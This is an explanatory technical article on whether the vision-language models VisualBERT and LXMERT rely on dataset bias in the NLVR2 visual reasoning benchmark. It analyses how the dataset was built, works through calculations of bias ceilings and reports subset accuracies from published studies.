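# Do VisualBERT and LXMERT exploit dataset bias in visual reasoning, and how can one test for it?

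## What are VisualBERT and LXMERT, and what counts as exploiting dataset bias?

VisualBERT and LXMERT are vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text together and produce an answer, a label or text. Both appeared in August 2019. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, the Allen Institute for AI and Peking University developed VisualBERT, and two researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill developed LXMERT. Both models extend BERT's method to images. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in missing words.

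Both also did well on NLVR2 (Natural Language Visual Reasoning for Real), which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is true of two photographs. A model can score well by checking the sentence against the photographs, which is the ability the test's makers wanted to measure, or by using some regularity in the data that happens to predict the right answer. Wu, Brantley and Artzi (2024) point out in *A Surprising Failure?* that vision-language models have repeatedly achieved strong results that later work had to qualify, because the models relied more on biases than on the match between image and text.

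### From a photograph and a sentence to an answer

Both models receive a photograph as a list of rectangular regions rather than raw pixels. An object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around things such as dogs and chairs, produces these regions and a vector of numbers describing the contents of each. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) keeps 36 regions per image and gives the model each region's 2,048-number vector and box coordinates. For NLVR2, *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) uses 144 regions per image. It supplies no box coordinates, which *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), a controlled comparison of five such models, notes as unusual. Any information VisualBERT has about where things are in a photograph must therefore come from the region vectors.

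A tokenizer meanwhile cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Tokens and regions then enter a transformer, a stack of layers whose main operation is attention. Attention updates each item in a list by mixing in information from other items. For an item $x$ and context items $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the layer computes a matching score $a_j$ between $x$ and each $y_j$, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum:

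$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(a_j)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j$$

The two models differ in when tokens and regions can draw on each other. VisualBERT processes both in a single stream, where every item can draw on every other in each of the 12 layers. LXMERT starts with two separate streams, with nine layers for the tokens and five for the regions. Five further layers then connect the streams. In each of these, tokens and regions first draw on each other through cross-attention, and then attention is applied within each stream.

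The designs are closer than they sound. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* writes the matching scores of a single-stream layer as a matrix of four blocks, with $L$ for language and $V$ for vision:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} S_{LL} & S_{LV} \\ S_{VL} & S_{VV} \end{pmatrix}$$

VisualBERT uses all four blocks at once. LXMERT's cross-attention uses only $S_{LV}$ and $S_{VL}$, and its other attention steps use only $S_{LL}$ and $S_{VV}$. So LXMERT is roughly a VisualBERT with the kind of mixing in each layer fixed in advance.

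### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Both models learn in stages. During pretraining, they learn in general how words and images relate from a large collection of images with text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one task, usually with a small classifier added on top of the network.

The most important pretraining task is masked-word prediction, in which some of the text is hidden (15% of the words, in LXMERT's case) and the network predicts the missing words from the remaining words and the image. Tan and Bansal give the example of a caption with "carrot" missing, where the other words aren't enough to determine the answer but the image is. LXMERT is also trained to predict masked image regions. When a region's vector is blanked out, the network predicts either the vector itself or the label that the detector had given the object.

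Both models are also trained on image-text matching. For LXMERT, the sentence is replaced half of the time with one from another image, and the model has to detect the mismatch. VisualBERT receives two captions. One always describes the image, and the other is equally likely to be a second caption of the same image or a random caption.

LXMERT was pretrained on much more data than VisualBERT. Li and colleagues started VisualBERT from BERT's weights and pretrained it on about 100,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with five captions each. Tan and Bansal trained LXMERT from scratch on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs, using 180,000 images from COCO and Visual Genome. About a third of the sentences are questions from three question-answering datasets, and LXMERT also learned to answer them in the second half of pretraining. This raised its accuracy from 72.4%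 to 74.9% on the NLVR2 development set, the examples researchers use to check a model while they work on it.

None of LXMERT's pretraining data comes from NLVR2, so LXMERT could learn quirks specific to that dataset only during fine-tuning. VisualBERT could also have learned them earlier, because Li and colleagues trained it on NLVR2's training examples between pretraining and fine-tuning. In that stage, it learned to predict masked words and whether the sentence was true.

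### The NLVR2 task and the scores

In *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) built NLVR2, a dataset of 107,292 examples. Each example has a sentence, a pair of photographs and a true-or-false label. One sentence is "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction." To judge it, a model has to find the trains in both photographs, add them up and compare their directions. Each sentence appears with 3.6 pairs of photographs on average, and nearly every sentence is true of some pairs and false of others.

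The public test set (Test-P) has 6,967 examples, and a second test set with unreleased labels (Test-U) has 6,970. Models are scored on accuracy, the share of examples they get right, and consistency, the share of sentences for which they are right on every image pair shown with that sentence.

| System | Test-P accuracy | Test-U accuracy | Test-U consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 51.1 | 51.4 | 4.6 |
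| Sentence-only model | 51.1 | 51.4 | 4.6 |
| Image-only model | 51.9 | 51.9 | 7.1 |
| Best system in the original 2018 comparison | 54.8 | 53.5 | 12.0 |
| VisualBERT | 67.0 | 67.3 | 26.9 |
| LXMERT | 74.5 | 76.2 | 42.1 |
| People | 96.3 | 96.1 | – |

The floor is 51%, not 50%, because the public test set has 3,558 true and 3,409 false examples (*Visual Tokens on Demand*, 2026). *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper on VisualBERT, lists the model's public-test score as 67.3, which is actually its Test-U score.

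Consistency is much the harsher metric, and a little arithmetic helps in reading it. The public test set has 6,967 examples for 1,995 sentences, or about 3.5 image pairs per sentence. If LXMERT's errors fell at random over the examples, its accuracy of 74.5% would give a consistency of about $0.745^{3.5} \approx 0.36$. Tan and Bansal report 39.7% on that set. For VisualBERT on Test-U the same sum gives $0.673^{3.5} \approx 0.25$, against a published 26.9%. A model that had really got hold of what a sentence means should tend to be right on all of its image pairs together, and there is only a faint sign of that here. (The sum is rough, since the number of pairs varies from sentence to sentence, which pushes the random figure up a bit.)

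NLVR2 shows two photographs at a time, while pretraining had used one, so both teams had to adapt their models. Li and colleagues put the sentence and the regions of both photographs into a single list and add a marker to each region for the photograph it belongs to. A train on the left can then draw on a train on the right in every layer. Tan and Bansal run LXMERT twice, once per photograph, each time with the whole sentence $s$, and join the two results in a small classifier:

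$$x_0 = \mathrm{LXMERT}(img_0, s), \qquad x_1 = \mathrm{LXMERT}(img_1, s)$$

$$z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(W_0[x_0; x_1] + b_0)\big), \qquad P(\text{true}) = \sigma(W_1 z + b_1)$$

Here $[x_0; x_1]$ is the vectors $x_0$ and $x_1$ joined end to end, the $W$s and $b$s are learned numbers, GeLU and LayerNorm are standard processing steps, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. LXMERT can't directly compare regions of one photograph with regions of the other. It must first encode everything relevant about each photograph in a single vector.

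LXMERT scored 7.5 points higher, even though this looks like the worse arrangement for a task about comparing photographs. Training data probably explain much of the gap. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* describes an experiment in which both models were pretrained on the same 2.7 million web captions with the same settings. VisualBERT then scored 71.3% on the public test set and LXMERT 69.1%. This reversal is somewhat uncertain, because that LXMERT run was the worst of ten and LXMERT seems to need longer training than the experiment allowed. The same study fine-tuned each model ten times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.3 points, but a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more.

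Newer models have long since overtaken both VisualBERT and LXMERT. *Bridging Hidden States in Vision-Language Models* (Fein-Ashley and Fein-Ashley, 2025) classes them as early approaches that depend on an object detector. Many later models cut the image into small patches and process those directly. The fairly small models compared in that paper score between 80.5% and 83.1% on NLVR2's public test set, while larger ones come close to human accuracy. Papers With Code 2's *Visual Reasoning on NLVR2 Test*, a community leaderboard, ranks the 2022 model BEiT-3 first at 92.58%. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) reports up to 93.7% for a model with 28 billion parameters, though on a small validation split rather than the test set. Researchers still use NLVR2, and *Visual Tokens on Demand* (October 2026) includes it among its benchmarks for reasoning over several images.

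### Three forms of bias

A dataset bias is a regularity in a dataset that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability the task is meant to test. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that uses such a regularity.

A dataset has language bias when the sentence or question alone predicts the answer. For example, if people writing sentences for a true-or-false test use "exactly" mainly in false statements, because a wrong count is easy to make up, a model could answer "false" whenever it sees "exactly", whatever the photographs show. Real datasets have this problem on a large scale. On VQA, a popular dataset of questions about images that is part of LXMERT's pretraining data, Tan and Bansal quote 44.3% accuracy for a model given only the question and 72.5% for LXMERT given both question and image.

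Visual bias means that the images alone predict the answer. Suppose the writers find snowy scenes striking and tend to choose them as the ones their sentence should be true of. A model could then answer "true" whenever there is snow and ignore the sentence.

A cross-modal shortcut uses both inputs, but in a shallow way. For example, given the sentence "The black dog is to the left of the red ball," a model might check only whether a black dog and a red ball appear anywhere in the image, and answer "true" if they do. If most false examples in the dataset are false because an object is missing, this rule will do very well even though it ignores the words "to the left of". The rule needs both the image and the sentence, so an experimenter who withholds one of them will see the score drop sharply and may wrongly conclude that the model reasons properly.

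NLVR2 guards against some of these better than others. Its makers designed it to limit language bias. Almost every sentence occurs with both labels, so the sentence alone gives almost no clue to the answer, and the sentence-only model in the table does exactly as well as always answering "true". The images had no such safeguard, because the writers themselves chose which image pairs their sentence would be true of, as Suhr and Artzi (2019) explain in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*. Suhr and colleagues also acknowledge a possible cross-modal shortcut, since a writer could get by with a sentence about a single object that happened to appear only in the chosen pairs. Their guidelines asked writers to avoid simple object identification, but the design did not rule it out.

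Later descriptions sometimes omit these differences. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks for models that combine images and text, states that pairing each sentence with several labelled image pairs minimises shortcut learning. This is right for shortcuts based on the sentence alone, but it does not follow for the other two kinds.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

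The claim that these models exploit dataset bias can mean that the dataset contains a bias, that a model could learn it, or that a given model uses it, and each of these needs separate evidence.

One can check whether a dataset contains a bias by counting its labels, without any model. Suhr and Artzi did this for NLVR2 and concluded that some visual bias likely exists. They also calculated that, in the worst case, a rule that ignores the sentence and always gives the most frequent label for each image pair would score 83.53% on the development set. Because the rule takes those labels from the same examples it is scored on, this figure is an upper limit and doesn't measure what a model can learn from the training examples.

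The evidence so far leans against the idea that a model could learn the bias. The image-only model of 2018 beat the always-"true" rule by less than one point on the public test set. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, fine-tuned LXMERT on NLVR2 with only the photographs or only the sentences, and its loss stayed at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the same as giving both answers equal probability. When Tan and Bansal trained LXMERT on NLVR2 without any pretraining, it scored 50.9% on the development set, the same as always answering "true". Even with the full training set, it learned no helpful cue from the photographs.

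However, a failed run on photographs alone does not prove that the photographs contain no usable hint, because training on NLVR2 can evidently fail even when there is something to learn. The network without pretraining also failed to learn the task when given both photographs and sentences, and some of Ma and Narayanan's runs with both inputs stayed at chance level.

A model uses a bias if some of its right answers would be lost without that regularity. The full-set scores are not enough to tell whether either model does this. VisualBERT's 67.0% and LXMERT's 74.5% are both below the 83.53% ceiling, so in principle either model could have reached its score without using the sentence.

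A model that can connect words with things in a picture may still exploit dataset bias, relying on easier cues when the training data contain them. In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues looked at where VisualBERT's attention goes when it processes captioned photographs. The best of its 144 attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) picked the right region for 50.8% of the people and objects named in the captions, compared with 17.3% for always choosing the object detector's most confident box. This is good evidence that VisualBERT can connect words with things in a picture, but they measured it on another dataset, before any fine-tuning on NLVR2.

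One can tell whether a model exploits the bias by comparing its scores on examples where the image cue can help and on examples where it cannot. Suhr and Artzi made this comparison by rescoring both models on the test examples whose image pair appears once with a true label and once with a false label. They concluded that the models largely do not take advantage of the bias.

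## Can the photographs alone give away the answer in NLVR2?

The photographs alone give away the answer in NLVR2 only slightly, as far as anyone has measured. Models trained on only the photographs have scored just about a point higher than always answering "true". The labels do depend somewhat on the photographs, but part of that dependence seems to lie in how an image pair compares with other pairs that the model is never given.

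### From eight photographs to four examples

Suhr and colleagues started from 124 kinds of animals and objects, such as gorillas and acorns, in the photo collection ImageNet. They wrote search queries that tend to return busy pictures ("two acorns" rather than "acorn") and used Google's similar-images tool to gather up to 16 related photographs at a time. Paid online workers threw out unsuitable images, such as collages and artwork, and marked the dull ones, such as a photograph of a single acorn. The team made a set from the eight best photographs in each search, for a total of 17,685 sets.

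The team then split each set at random into four image pairs and showed all four to a worker, who picked two and wrote a sentence that was true of those two and false of the others. One worker, shown four pairs of acorn photographs, wrote that one image shows exactly two brown acorns on green leaves, with their caps back to back. Each sentence yielded four examples, two labeled "true" and two labeled "false". Suhr and colleagues issued two such writing tasks for every set, so most image pairs appear with two different sentences.

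In the final step, validation, a worker saw one image pair and its sentence, without the other three pairs, and judged whether the sentence was true. The team dropped the 8.5% of examples where this judgement disagreed with the writer's choice. For the development and test sets, they collected four more judgements per example and removed cases on which people disagreed.

The procedure blocks language bias because each sentence is true of two image pairs and false of two others, whatever words the writer chooses. Validation then removes some examples, which leaves slightly more true labels than false ones.

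Nothing similar holds for image pairs. In each writing task, half of the pairs get the label "true", but both writers who see a particularly striking pair could choose to make their sentences true of it, and both could pass over a dull one. Only 99 people wrote the 31,418 sentences, over 300 each on average, so one person's taste in pictures could affect many labels.

Suhr and colleagues could have prevented this by choosing the two "true" pairs at random. They explain that for some selections it was too difficult to write a sentence that told the pairs apart, so they let the writers choose. With eight similar photographs of acorns, for example, there may be nothing that the first and third pairs share and the second and fourth lack. For NLVR, the dataset's 2017 predecessor, the researchers drew the images by computer, so they could make sure that true and false examples of a sentence contained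 the same objects in different arrangements, which isn't possible with real photographs.

A dataset would need at least one true and one false sentence for every image to block visual bias as firmly as NLVR2 blocks language bias. Two later yes-or-no tests, POPE and MME, do roughly this by including questions with each answer about the same images. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) found that models needed the image and the question together on only four of 23 benchmarks, including POPE and MME. The designers of many of the others had worked to remove language bias but had let visual bias in. On MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, models that received the right image with an unrelated question still beat the random baseline by 41%.

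### Image pairs that appear more than once

Suhr and Artzi tested for visual bias by comparing the labels that the same image pair received in two writing tasks. This comparison can show, at least on average, whether writers tend to choose certain pairs, which a single label can't. If writers chose without regard to the photographs, a pair that appears twice would have the same label both times in half of all cases. A higher rate means that something about the photographs influences the label.

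Each example's identifier shows where the repeats come from. According to Hugging Face's *NLVR2*, a hosted copy of the dataset, the identifier contains the number of the original eight-photograph set, the image pair's position in that set (0 to 3) and the sentence number (0 or 1). So one set gives an image pair at most two sentences. When a pair appears twice, both writers normally saw it next to the same three other pairs. A pair that appears three or more times must have been in more than one set, which happened rarely and by chance.

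Suhr and Artzi counted the repeated image pairs in the training data:

| Times the pair appears | Same label every time, observed | Same label every time, expected by chance | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.8% (21,267) | 50.0% (16,933) | 33,866 |
| 3 | 37.1% (128) | 25.0% (86.3) | 345 |
| 4 | 27.3% (103) | 12.5% (47.1) | 377 |
| 5 | 17.9% (5) | 6.3% (1.8) | 28 |
| 6 | 11.1% (1) | 3.1% (0.3) | 9 |

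In every row, the labels agree more often than chance would predict. The last two rows contain too few pairs to be strong evidence, but the excess in the first is beyond doubt. If the labels were random, the number of agreeing pairs would typically be within about 100 of 16,933, and the actual count is 4,334 higher. Repeats are also common, since the rows together account for 70,469 of the 86,373 training examples, or about 82%.

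(Anyone who reads the report itself will find a different expected number for pairs that appear three times. The text gives "around 43", while the table gives 86.3. The table is right. Three labels can agree by being all true or all false, each with a chance of 1/8, and 43 is what one gets by counting only one of these.)

Suhr and Artzi suggest that writers favour the two most similar pairs among the four, because a writer has to find something that two pairs have in common, and it's easiest to start from two that already look alike. If two of four acorn pairs show brown acorns on green leaves, while the third shows acorns in a bowl and the fourth a squirrel, most people would pick the first two. Another writer given the same four pairs would probably pick the same two, so the labels would agree.

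A simple model can estimate how strong this habit would have to be. Suppose each set has one obvious choice of two pairs, and a writer takes it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks two pairs at random. Two writers who both take the obvious choice give every pair the same label. In all other cases, they agree on half of the pairs on average. The rate of agreement is then $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q^2$, which equals 62.8% when $q$ is about 0.51. The data are therefore consistent with writers taking the obvious choice about half of the time.

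If this explanation is right, the bias is hard for a model to exploit. A model would have to see all four pairs to tell which two are the most similar, and an NLVR2 example contains only one pair. The brown acorns on green leaves, for example, would have been the odd ones out in a set full of squirrels. Suhr and Artzi therefore think the bias probably exists only in the context of the other pairs and may become irrelevant in the task as models see it.

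### How much a perfect guesser could gain

The agreement rate also limits how useful the bias could be, even to someone who understood it completely. Suhr and Artzi do not make the following calculation, but it uses only their 62.8% figure.

Let $p$ be the chance that a writer makes a particular image pair one of the "true" ones. If two writers choose independently, the chance that they give the pair the same label is

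$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

When $p$ is one half, this is 50%, and it rises as $p$ moves away from one half in either direction. Averaging over all image pairs that appear twice gives

$$0.628 = \tfrac12 + 2\,E\!\left[\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad E\!\left[\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\right] = 0.064$$

Now imagine someone who knows $p$ for every image pair and always gives the likelier label. This person is right with probability $\tfrac12 + |p - \tfrac12|$. An average distance can never exceed the square root of the average squared distance, so the expected accuracy is at most

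$$\tfrac12 + \sqrt{0.064} \approx 0.753$$

A model that knew the writers' preferences perfectly would thus reach at most about 75% accuracy on repeated image pairs. It would reach 75% only if every pair favored one label to the same moderate degree, with $p$ near 0.25 or 0.75. If instead the label were certain for about a quarter of the pairs and 50/50 for the rest, the same 62.8% agreement would allow an accuracy of only 62.8%.

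The calculation assumes that both writers have the same $p$ for a given image pair and that neither choice influences the other. The second assumption may not hold exactly if the same person sometimes did both tasks for a set. That person might have repeated the earlier choice out of habit, which would make the bias look larger than it is, or avoided it to write a fresh sentence, which would make it look smaller. The calculation also ignores any effect of validation on which repeats were kept.

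More importantly, $p$ here is specific to an image pair within one set of four. A model given only the image pair can't estimate this $p$ unless the preference carries over from one set to another. The rows for three and four appearances allow a rough check, because those pairs occurred in more than one set.

Take a pair with three labels, two from one set and one from another. The first two agree 62.8% of the time. If preferences depended entirely on the neighbouring pairs, and the neighbours in the two sets were unrelated, the third label would match them half of the time, and all three would agree in 31.4% of cases. If preferences depended entirely on the image pair itself, $p$ would be the same everywhere, and the rate would be

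$$E\left[p^3 + (1-p)^3\right] = \tfrac14 + 3 \times 0.064 \approx 44.2\%$$

The observed rate, 37.1%, lies roughly in the middle. For pairs with four labels, two from each of two sets, the same reasoning predicts 19.7% if only the neighbours matter and at least 32.5% if only the pair itself matters. Suhr and Artzi observed 27.3%.

So the bias probably doesn't vanish entirely outside its context, although Suhr and Artzi hoped it might. Perhaps half of it stays with the image pair. On these figures, someone who saw only the pair and knew everything about its general appeal could reach an accuracy of between 67% and 70%. These estimates are uncertain because, with only a few hundred pairs, each observed rate could be off by about five percentage points. Two sets that contain the same pair of photographs may well share other photographs too, in which case the neighbours were not unrelated and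 the pair's own share of the bias is smaller.

### Where the 83.53% comes from

Suhr and Artzi's worst case for the development set is much higher, at 83.53%. A rule gets this score by ignoring the sentence and giving each image pair its most frequent label in that same set. The score seems alarming for a dataset built to require both the sentence and the images.

The subset sizes they report are enough to rebuild it. The development set has 6,982 examples, and no image pair occurs in it more than twice. The balanced subset, where the pair appears once with each label, has 2,300 examples. The unbalanced subset, where it appears twice with the same label, has 3,562. This leaves 1,120 examples whose image pair appears only once. The rule gets all of these right, because the most frequent label of a single example is simply its answer. It also gets the whole unbalanced subset right, and exactly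 half of the balanced subset:

$$\frac{1{,}120 + 3{,}562 + 1{,}150}{6{,}982} = \frac{5{,}832}{6{,}982} \approx 83.53\%$$

Most of this score would remain if there were no bias at all. Suppose that a coin flip had decided every label. Half of the repeated pairs would then have the same label twice, and the rule would get both examples right. The other half would have one label of each kind, and the rule would get one example right. That makes 75% on the 5,862 examples with a repeated pair, and the rule would still have the answers to the 1,120 others:

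$$\frac{1{,}120 + 0.75 \times 5{,}862}{6{,}982} \approx 79.0\%$$

So only about 4.5 of the 83.53 points come from the writers' preferences. The rest comes from building the rule with the same answers it is then tested on. To judge how biased NLVR2 is, the distance from 79.0% therefore matters far more than the distance from 50%, though the 83.53% is easily mistaken for a measure of bias by itself. The coin-flip comparison is also an added calculation that Suhr and Artzi don't report.

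The same counts give a fairer ceiling on accuracy from the photographs alone. Of the 2,931 repeated pairs in the development set, 1,781 (60.8%) have the same label twice, slightly less than in the training data. Using the formula for a perfect guesser, this puts the ceiling on expected accuracy at about 73%. LXMERT scored 74.9% on the development set, just above the ceiling, so even complete knowledge of the writers' preferences wouldn't account for its whole score. VisualBERT scored 67.4%, which is below the ceiling, so the calculation can't rule out that it reached that score from the photographs alone.

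### What models trained on one input have learned

A guesser would need perfect knowledge to reach the ceiling of 73% or 75%. A real model has to learn from training examples what makes writers favour an image pair, then recognise it in new photographs.

A model could exploit the bias by memorising labels for image pairs, which would work well within the training data. Predicting each pair's most frequent label would be right on about 85% of the training examples, and someone who had seen only one of a pair's two labels could predict the other with 62.8% accuracy. Memorising should help little on the development and test sets, because Suhr and colleagues kept all examples from the same set of eight photographs in the same split. A test pair could match a training pair only if the two photographs had also appeared together in another set of eight. Such matches should be rare, since only about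 1.5% of distinct image pairs in the training data appear more than twice, which requires a second set. To exploit the photographs on unseen data, a model needs a cue that applies to new photographs, such as writers' preference for crowded scenes or large animals.

In 2018, Suhr and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict the answer from the photographs without the sentence. They ran both photographs through ResNet-152, a standard image-recognition network, and trained the classifier on the resulting vectors. Over three runs, its average accuracy was 60.1% on the training data and 51.6% on the development set, where always answering "true" scores 50.9%. The classifier had memorised some of the training pairs and learned almost nothing that helped it on new ones.

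To decide when to stop training the baseline, Suhr and colleagues held back 5% of the training examples and made sure that no sentence appeared in both parts. They do not mention doing the same for photographs. If they didn't, many of the held-back image pairs would also have appeared in the rest of the training data, so memorising pairs would have looked like progress. A stopping rule based on unseen photographs might have found a slightly better model, though probably not a very different one.

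This baseline also has a higher consistency than always answering "true" (8.4% against 3.9% on the development set), but the difference isn't a sign of visual bias. Nearly every sentence has both labels among its image pairs, so a constant answer almost never gets all of them right. With about 3.5 pairs per sentence, random guessing would get all of them right for roughly $0.5^{3.5} \approx 9\%$ of the sentences.

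The sentence-only baseline was a recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. Even on the training data, it did no better than always answering "true". Suhr and colleagues also added BERT, which is very good at picking up patterns in text, to FiLM, one of the systems they tested that use both the sentence and the photographs, but this did not improve the results.

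The networks of 2018 may have been too weak to find a subtle cue, since even those given both inputs scored below 55%. Madaan, Makino and colleagues (2024), in *Jointly Modeling Inter- & Intra-Modality Dependencies for Multi-modal Learning*, provide a better test because they used FIBER, a 2022 vision-language model that can do the task. They trained it five times with each kind of input. They also multiplied the predictions of the separate photograph and sentence models, so that the combined model could use cues from both inputs but could not check the sentence against the photographs.

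| Input | 2018 baselines, development set (%) | FIBER, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "true") | 50.9 | – |
| Sentence only | 50.9 ± 0.0 | 52.97 ± 0.73 |
| Photographs only | 51.6 ± 0.2 | 52.05 ± 0.91 |
| Separate models, combined | – | 54.31 ± 0.37 |
| Both together | 53.4 ± 0.4 | 85.29 ± 1.01 |

(The 2018 figure for both inputs together is for the simplest combined network, which joins the same kinds of image and text vectors.)

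FIBER gained over 30 points when it had both inputs, and almost nothing from the photographs alone. If the floor is the usual 51%, its image-only score is about one point above it, and scores varied by nearly a point between runs. The sentence-only score is, if anything, slightly higher, although the dataset's design is supposed to protect better against guessing from the sentence. A small imbalance left over from validation could explain that, or the floor may have been slightly different, since the paper reports a dataset of 59,677 examples rather than the full 107,292. The combined score of 54.31% is harder to dismiss as noise, and suggests that the two inputs contain weak hints that together add perhaps three points.

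Madaan, Makino and their co-authors attribute the low scores to the careful construction of NLVR2, citing Suhr and Artzi when they describe its design. They say this construction eliminates language and visual biases. That claim is too strong, since Suhr and Artzi's counts show that writers' choices were not neutral. The FIBER result adds evidence that the photographs alone contain very little that a capable model, trained in the ordinary way, can use to predict the answer.

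LXMERT also stayed at chance level when Ma and Narayanan trained it on the photographs alone. They also measured how many examples it needs to start learning the task from both the photographs and the text. Half of the runs started learning with about 2,550 examples, and the researchers estimate from a fitted curve that nearly all would with 64,000, the largest amount in their experiments. This makes it less likely that LXMERT failed on the photographs alone merely because training on NLVR2 is unreliable, although a faint cue could need far more data than the full task does.

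Their measure would also have missed a very small cue. The loss they report is 0.6931 at chance level. A model that guessed correctly 52% of the time from the photographs, and assigned each guess a 52% probability, would lower it only to 0.6923. At 60% accuracy the loss would fall to 0.673, which would be hard to overlook. The LXMERT runs are therefore good evidence against a strong cue in the photographs, but they are compatible with a cue that raises accuracy by about a percentage point, like the one that the 2018 baseline and FIBER may have picked up.

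## Did the two models lose accuracy when the image cue was removed?

VisualBERT and LXMERT were about one percentage point less accurate on examples where the photographs alone can't reveal the answer than they were overall. On the development set, VisualBERT scored 67.4% overall and 66.0% on these examples, while LXMERT scored 74.9% and 74.0%. The gap is two or three points when these examples are compared with those where an image cue could help most, and it is close to zero on the hidden test set. The gap may also have little to do with bias, because the groups of examples seem to differ in difficulty.

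### Sorting the examples by image pair

Suhr and Artzi left the trained models as they were. They sorted the examples of each evaluation set into groups and scored the groups separately. The sorting works like this:

1. Group all examples by image pair, whatever their sentences.
2. If a pair occurs twice, once with the label "true" and once with "false", put both examples in the balanced subset.
3. If a pair occurs twice with the same label, put both examples in the unbalanced subset.
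4. Leave out the pairs that occur only once.

No image pair occurs more than twice in an evaluation set, so these rules cover every case. They divide the development set into 2,300 balanced and 3,562 unbalanced examples, with 1,120 in neither group. Both models were trained on data in which the labels depend somewhat on the photographs, so both could have learned the bias.

Suhr and Artzi report accuracy on the subsets but not consistency. The sorting splits up a sentence's image pairs, so one may be in the balanced subset, two in the unbalanced subset and the last in neither. Consistency would be much easier to achieve on a sentence with one remaining pair than on one with four.

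### An image-only rule gets exactly half right

Take any rule $f$ that looks at an image pair $x$ and answers "true" or "false" without the sentence. In the balanced subset, each $x$ occurs in two examples, one with a sentence $s_1$ that is true of it and one with a sentence $s_2$ that is false of it. The rule gives the same answer $f(x)$ both times, so it is right once and wrong once. With $n$ image pairs there are $2n$ examples, and

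$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{n}{2n} = \frac12$$

A rule that uses only the photographs scores 50%, even if it identifies exactly which photographs the writers found striking. A rule that answers at random, saying "true" with a probability $r(x)$ that depends on the photographs, gets $r(x) + (1 - r(x)) = 1$ example right per pair on average, which is also half. Always answering "true" is one such rule, so the baseline here is 50%, compared with 51% on the full set.

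On the development set, an image-only rule gets 1,150 of the 2,300 balanced examples right. VisualBERT got about 1,518 right and LXMERT about 1,702. To exceed 1,150, a model must get both examples right in some pairs, which requires giving different answers to two sentences about the same photographs. VisualBERT must have done this for at least 368 of the 1,150 pairs, and LXMERT for at least 552.

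The calculation with a perfect guesser showed that, in theory, a model could have matched VisualBERT's development score without using the sentences, if it knew the writers' preferences completely. VisualBERT's result on the balanced subset rules out that explanation, although a model could still do well on this subset by using the sentence only in a shallow way, through a cross-modal shortcut.

### What a partial cue would do to the scores

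A model might use the sentence most of the time and still fall back on the photographs when the sentence is difficult. Suppose that it follows an image cue on a share $q$ of the examples and otherwise judges the sentence against the photographs, with accuracy $a$. On the unbalanced subset, the cue is right at some rate $c$. On the balanced subset, it is right half of the time, by the argument above. The two accuracies are

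$$U = qc + (1-q)a, \qquad B = \frac{q}{2} + (1-q)a$$

and the gap between them is

$$U - B = q\left(c - \tfrac12\right)$$

For example, suppose a model follows the cue on 20% of the examples and uses visual reasoning on the rest, where it is right 70% of the time. If the cue is right on 80% of the unbalanced examples and 50% of the balanced ones, the model scores $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 72\%$ on the unbalanced subset and $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 66\%$ on the balanced subset. The gap is six points, or $0.2 \times 0.3$.

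The model's ordinary accuracy $a$ cancels out of the gap, so the comparison is useful for both weak and strong models. However, $a$ cancels only if the two subsets are equally difficult. The formula also assumes that the model follows the cue equally often in both.

The balanced score is also slightly lower than it would be if the model had never learned the cue. In the example, the model uses the cue for a fifth of its answers and gets only half of those right, when it would have got 70% right with proper judgement. The cue therefore lowers the model's score by four points on the balanced subset (from 70% to 66%) and raises it by two on the unbalanced subset.

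### The scores on all three evaluation sets

Suhr and Artzi scored both models on the development set, the public test set and the hidden test set. Two years later, in *Reasoning over Vision and Language*, Shevchenko, Teney and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement on the public test set with an LXMERT they had retrained from its published code. They needed a baseline for testing whether facts from a knowledge base improve such models.

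| Evaluation set | Model | All examples | Balanced | Unbalanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | VisualBERT | 67.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 3.1 |
| Development | LXMERT | 74.9 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 2.4 |
| Public test | VisualBERT | 67.0 | 65.7 | 68.6 | 2.9 |
| Public test | LXMERT | 74.5 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 2.9 |
| Public test | LXMERT, retrained 2021 | 71.31 | 70.34 | 72.45 | 2.11 |
| Hidden test | VisualBERT | 67.3 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 0.9 |
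| Hidden test | LXMERT | 76.2 | 76.6 | 76.5 | −0.1 |

Suhr and Artzi mainly compare each subset with the full set, and describe a small drop on the balanced examples and a small rise on the unbalanced ones. The gap in the last column is a better measure, because the full set includes the balanced subset. About a third of the development examples are therefore on both sides of the comparison. Writing $A$ for accuracy on the full set and $S$ for accuracy on the pairs that occur once, and weighting each group by its share of the 6,982 examples,

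$$A - B = 0.51\,(U - B) + 0.16\,(S - B)$$

So the drop from the full set to the balanced subset is only about half of the gap between the two subsets. It also depends on the pairs that occur once, which are irrelevant to the comparison. On the hidden test set, LXMERT's scores on the two subsets are practically equal, but the pairs that occur once lower its full-set score. Its balanced score is therefore 0.4 points higher than its full-set score, as if removing the cue had helped.

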